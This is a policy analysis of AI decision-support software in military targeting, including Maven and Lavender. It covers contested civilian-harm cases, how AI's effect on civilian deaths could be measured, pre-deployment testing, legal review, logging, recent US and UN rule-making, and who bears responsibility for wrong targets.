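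The US military denies that it harmed civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, told reporters that the van had "displayed hostile intent", and the 2020 review concluded that the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots. A pilot had seen further explosions and taken them as a sign of weapons on board, but the review could not establish what had exploded. One of its analysts recommended a secret annex with the intelligence on who the men were, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

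According to Just Security's *A New Standard for Evidence of Civilian Harm*, the military also dismissed outside evidence partly because photographs lacked metadata, such as time and place, which it appears never to have required before. It then opened a second review, which it told NPR was nearly finished (*The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians*, 2024). Shabibi writes that the military never released the results. The public evidence favours Barakat. He has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike, and the military has published no intelligence linking the men to an armed group.

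NPR's reports do not mention AI, so the evidence for Maven's part in the attack rests on Manson's account. If she is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People then took about a minute to decide that it was hostile. But without the detection, they might have noticed the van later or not at all. Higher recall can therefore increase civilian harm when troops lack the time or evidence to identify what the software finds. An early alert could also have protected the men if the troops had used it to warn them sooner.

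### Claims that AI protects civilians

Palantir, which sells the Maven software, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, contains no figures on strikes or casualties. Maven's detection of a person in the bushes whom human screeners had missed is better evidence that the software could help protect civilians. But such a detection protects a civilian only if somebody recognises the person as a civilian and changes the attack. Semafor's argument about Minab is a prediction and doesn't document any harm avoided.

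A reported fall in civilian deaths per strike after a command adopted AI would not by itself show that AI had reduced the harm. The command might have tightened its rules in the same year, moved from striking towns to striking remote camps, or changed whom it counts as a civilian. A document that The Intercept (2019) obtained shows that US Africa Command judged credible only 2 of 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018. The document and a former commander's remarks suggest that the command may count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. The Intercept (2020) adds that relaxed targeting standards may lead the command to count more dead civilians as combatants, so looser rules could lower the official toll while raising the real one.

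Counts of civilian deaths vary widely by source. In Somalia since 2007, the US military has confirmed 5, while Airwars estimates at least 91. The Pentagon's review counts the two Qurmos as combatants, but Airwars names them in its casualty records. Official claims have also become harder to check because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty figures and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to the Antiwar.com article *US Launches a Series of Airstrikes in Somalia, Civilians Reported Killed*.

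Critics of AI also sometimes cite figures that don't measure its effect on civilian harm. Futurism cites a report that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran with intelligence from Claude, and adds that the attacks had killed at least 1,332 civilians by 6 March 2026. Without a comparable campaign that did not use AI, readers cannot tell from these figures whether Claude raised the toll, lowered it or made no difference.

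### What a sound comparison would need

To measure AI's effect on civilian harm, researchers would first have to know which attacks used it, and the US military may not know this itself. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Moore said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

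When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it was used in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. The NGA already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into the record of each strike, along with what the software had done, the military could say whether AI was used in a given strike.

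The records would also have to include rejected targets. Suppose software examines 1,000 proposed targets and flags 20 as schools or clinics, and staff drop them. The list of strikes will contain only the other 980, so a study of strikes alone would miss the software's main benefit. It would also miss valid targets that staff dropped because the software flagged them by mistake.

Comparing harm per attack with and without AI requires counting harm the same way in both cases, preferably with a method that includes interviews with survivors. The count of civilian deaths must also include those caused by reasonable mistakes, even though such mistakes may excuse the troops. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the Barisha review focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had mistaken civilians for combatants.

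The hardest requirement is a set of comparable attacks without AI. Semafor's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Comparing all attacks with AI to all attacks without it would therefore partly compare trucks on a road with buildings that analysts have studied for years. A gradual rollout offers a better opportunity. Lawfare's review of Manson's book mentions that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. If similar units received it at different times, researchers could calculate

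effect of AI = change in units that received it − change in units still waiting for it

For example, deaths per strike in Somalia rose by 0.13 after Maven arrived. If the rate had risen by 0.20 in similar operations under the same new rules but without Maven, the estimated effect of Maven would be 0.07 fewer deaths per strike. If the rate in those operations had stayed the same, the estimated effect would be 0.13 more.

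Such a study would also need far more strikes than the 217 in the Somalia analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten, it would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without. The war with Iran provides enough strikes, but US forces used Maven throughout, so the military would have to identify the attacks in which the software was not used, or compare units that relied on it to different degrees.

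## Testing, limits on use and responsibility for errors

Armed forces already use targeting software, and it will be a long time before anyone has compared enough strikes to know how it affects civilians. Until then, the protection of civilians depends on the tests a force runs before it adopts the software and the limits it sets afterwards. International law requires some of these tests and limits, but many are voluntary.

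### Testing before deployment

A test predicts how software will perform in a war only if the test data resemble what the software will encounter there. A force preparing for a winter campaign needs winter pictures of the region, taken with the sensors it will use and showing the local civilian traffic. It also needs separate results for each class of object and each condition. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers in clear weather and 30% in snow, and nine tenths of the launchers in the test appear in clear weather. Its average recall is

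0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

which is far too optimistic for a snowy day.

Separate results require many more pictures. The errors that endanger civilians most, such as taking a bus for a launcher, may be rare, and a small test can easily miss them. If software makes no such error on n pictures of different buses, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about

3 / n

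A model that makes no errors on 300 buses could still have an error rate as high as one in 100. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, testers need an error-free result on 3,000 buses, and on another 3,000 to establish the same limit in snow. A unit that retrains a model overnight can't run tests this large. It can run the new version on a stored set of test pictures to check whether the model has become worse, and until fuller tests are done, it can limit the new version to deciding where analysts look first.

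Testers also need to test the staff and the software together. They can give similar teams the same cases, some with false records, and let only half the teams use the software. A new program may recognise trucks better than the old one and still fail this test if staff trust it so much that they approve more wrong targets.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain the AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law. The 2026 act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems. A system is "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a program that forty analysts use to score suspected fighters would not, though its mistakes could be just as deadly. The act sets no minimum level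 of performance, so a model could do badly in its assessment and stay in service.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the timetable can keep up with AI development. They also quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo covers military AI in general, but a targeting office that followed it would struggle to justify waiting for 3,000 pictures of buses.

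### Legal review of software that only advises

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have ratified the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only advises.

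Opponents of requiring a legal review for target-ranking software argue that it injures nobody and that a commander can ignore it. They add that if influencing an attack were enough to require a review, lawyers would also have to review maps, binoculars and weather forecasts. Supporters reply that "means or method" must cover more than "weapon" does, and that a program that ranks people for attack shapes how a force fights at least as much as a new bomb does. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews supports a broad reading, since it treats the way a force uses its weapons as a method.

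A third option is to review a program if its output is used directly in decisions about whom or what to attack. That would include Lavender and exclude weather forecasting software. This seems the most workable rule, but it fits language models badly because the same model may both summarise evidence on a target and draft a supply order. Lawyers would have to review each use of the model instead of the model itself.

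The dispute over whether Article 36 requires a review has limited practical importance, because a force can review a program and set conditions on its use without settling it, and must verify each target in any case. Almost any recognition program has some lawful use, so few would fail a review outright, and the benefit comes from the conditions that lawyers attach. They could allow a program to look for launchers in open country, forbid staff to use it on phone records, and ask for a new review whenever developers change the training data.

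### Limits during use

A force can restrict a model to the theatre, season, sensors and object classes for which it did well in tests. It can also restrict what the model is used for. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

Intelligence can have an expiry date. Suppose a force wants each record of what a site is used for to have at least a 98% chance of still being correct. If a share r of such sites change their use each year, staff must recheck a record after

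t = ln 0.98 / ln (1 − r)

years. If 1% of air bases change their use in a year, this gives two years. If 10% of rented warehouses do, it gives ten weeks. Both rates are invented, but a force could estimate real ones from its own corrected records.

An expiry date does little if staff can ignore it, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts on old records before the Minab strike. Aydogan reports that one of CNN's sources said of the intelligence, "It was obviously old info." The software could remove an expired target from the list until somebody rechecks it, and let a commander override this only by entering a reason under their own name. A commander who expects a missile launch within minutes could still attack, but one who wants to bomb a building that has stood for twenty years would have to explain why the attack can't wait a day for the recheck.

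Rules on independent confirmation should specify what counts as independent, such as a source newer than the record and not derived from it. According to Semafor, military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list, and a site that anyone had identified as a school would have come off it. But the lawyers can't identify a school just by reading the list. The screen should show both the date of the latest evidence and the model's error rate in the current conditions.

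Someone also needs the authority to switch a model off, and a rule for when to do so. In a hypothetical example, staff check 50 randomly chosen detections a day against new evidence. If the model's precision is 90%, an average of five will be wrong, and 11 or more will be wrong on about one day in 100. If precision has dropped to 70%, 11 or more will be wrong on nine days out of ten. A force that suspends the model after finding 11 or more errors in a day will usually stop a failing model on the first day and rarely stop a good one. The Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality, according to a commentary by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy in Focus.

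### Logs, corrections and compensation

When Airwars asked the US military what part AI had played in a strike, the military could not establish it. To do so, a force needs a log of the model version, the data the model used, the threshold, the ranking weights, what the screen displayed, and who approved the target and when. For a language model, the log should also include the prompt and the passages the search retrieved. The force also has to keep old versions of its models, because investigators can't rerun a deleted one.

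Logs can mislead investigators. A log can show that a folder was open for half an hour even if nobody was reading it. But logs can protect staff, for example by recording an analyst's warning that others ignored.

If investigators find a false record, staff should correct it in the database that others copy from, and then look for records with the same origin. For example, if a compound's false label came from a 2013 survey, staff should check every other site in that survey.

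A state must make reparation for harm it causes by violating IHL. If its forces kill civilians through a reasonable mistake, they may not have violated IHL, and then the state owes the families nothing under that rule. Many states make voluntary payments in such cases. The Pentagon made none in 2020, although Congress had authorised up to $3 million a year. A voluntary scheme that also covered reasonable mistakes would suit AI-supported targeting, because families wouldn't have to prove what a secret program did.

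### What changed after Minab

Central Command has tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike, and has added more public information about civilian activity near targets. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. A source quoted by Hindustan Times said that Palantir's new tools look for "factors that would disqualify a target".

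A program that looks for reasons to remove a target is useful because it may find the school entrance that a program looking for naval bases ignores. But there appear to be no public figures on how many false records the tools have found or missed.

How much such a recheck adds depends on the sources it uses. The share of false records it catches is

share caught = share contradicted in a source the program can read × share of those contradictions it notices

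Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong. The table uses invented rates.

| Recheck | Contradicted in a readable source | Noticed by the program | Wrong targets caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads only the database that supplied the target | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Also reads recent images | 60% | 90% | 27 |
| The same sources, with a better model | 60% | 99% | 30 |
| The first model, with business listings and analysts' notes as well | 90% | 90% | 41 |

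If the program reads only the original database, it can find little beyond entries that contradict themselves. Adding sources helps much more than improving the model. The extra public information is probably the most valuable of the reported changes, because the Minab school was in business listings. It is unclear whether Maven can now also read tools like the one that held the 2019 remark.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a target as a school and staff drop the target, the school may keep its military label in those databases until a person changes it, and planners at another command could put it on a new target list.

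People also have to investigate what the software flags, but before the war the Pentagon had dismissed many of the specialists in this work. About 200 people once worked on preventing and responding to civilian harm, around 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that the administration eliminated about 90% of this mission and left most commands with one adviser at most. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts it had cut. In the earlier example, a single adviser would need almost three working days to check the 135 targets that the screening program flagged. Analysts and lawyers can share the work, but they would be checking a list they built and approved themselves.

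### International and American rules

Most commitments that cover decision support are not binding, and the main talks that might produce a binding treaty are about autonomous weapons.

| Rule or process | Covers decision support? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (duty to verify) | Yes | On its parties, and probably on all states as custom |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 (review of new weapons) | Disputed | On its parties |
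| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit documents | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No | Undecided |
| 2026 NDAA, assessment of AI models | Yes, from 500 users | On the Pentagon |
| 2026 NDAA, notice of waivers | No | On the Pentagon |
| Drafts of the 2027 NDAA | Yes | Not law as of mid-November 2026 |

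The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise to conduct legal reviews, to test AI for clearly defined uses, to train staff against automation bias, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These match many of the safeguards above, but the declaration has no inspectors or penalties.

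The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar principles. About 60 states supported the documents from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, including decision support, throughout its life cycle. A year later it passed a resolution arranging informal talks in Geneva. These resolutions are recommendations, though they can show what most states believe the law requires.

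The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at the review conference in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop".

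A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC also noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

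Even a strict treaty might not affect Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern weapons that need no human approval to attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). An armed force could comply by having an officer approve each name with a click. The treaty would cover decision-support systems only if it also specified what that officer must know and be able to do.

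American law could change sooner. The 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review within 30 days and give reasons, but this does not apply to software that only recommends targets. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would close much of this gap by making the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that in ordinary planning many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches a decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours oversight but worries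 that restrictions will outlast the weaknesses that justified them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to that effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft takes that undefined phrase from Directive 3000.09.

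The draft's technical requirements may matter more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists records of the data and logic used to select targets, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

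Small differences in wording determine what such laws cover. The duty in U.S. Senate bill S. 4682 would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" of the Pentagon, which clearly includes Maven. Another Senate bill, S. 4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Because of the "or", a weapon that identifies targets but leaves selecting and engaging them to an operator would count as autonomous, although it is semi-autonomous under the current directive.

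The House version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill, which includes a program for reporting AI incidents, passed on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. On 17 November, after Democrats won both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

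### Who is responsible for a wrong target

Hudson describes how everyone involved can shift responsibility to someone else. Palantir can say it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon can say the software only supports decisions, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked. Critics call this a responsibility gap. Defenders of existing law reply that each party already has duties, which using software does not remove.

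If an analyst neglects her duty to verify a target, the military can discipline her, but a war crime generally requires intent or, in the view of some courts, recklessness. The same limit applies when no AI is involved. In 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none, because it concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

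A commander is responsible for her own orders and, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for crimes by subordinates that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Some argue that this leaves a gap when software makes an error, because software can't commit a crime and an analyst who honestly believed it hasn't committed one either, so there is no subordinate's crime for which to hold the commander responsible. Others reply that she can be held responsible for her own decision. If she approved 200 names knowing that nobody had checked them, she took a risk with civilian lives, and the software's score does not excuse her. This reply is sound where courts accept recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did for attacks on civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court usually requires intent and knowledge, so the same commander might escape conviction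 there.

In theory, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But it is hard to find a court that will hear the case. Relatives of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system of the USS Vincennes. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims, without admitting legal liability, to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. Hindustan Times suggests that the UN mission's report on Minab could eventually help efforts to pursue accountability in international courts. But neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court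 could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case.

Suppliers have strong protection in US courts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a supplier a reason to disclose its software's weaknesses. It does not help much when the problem is a misunderstanding about what the software does, as when staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and Palantir said this was not its job. A contract could prevent such misunderstandings by stating which checks the software performs and which office performs the rest.

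Honest mistakes went unpunished long before AI, and somebody nearly always had a duty to prevent them, as the defenders say. The critics' complaint is stronger if it is about the difficulty of proving fault. When one agency labels a target, a program ranks it and an officer with 200 other entries to review approves it, everyone involved can honestly say they relied on the other steps, and a prosecutor has to prove what one of them knew. Responsibility was reportedly clearer at Minab, because Central Command had to check what the Defense Intelligence Agency sent it.
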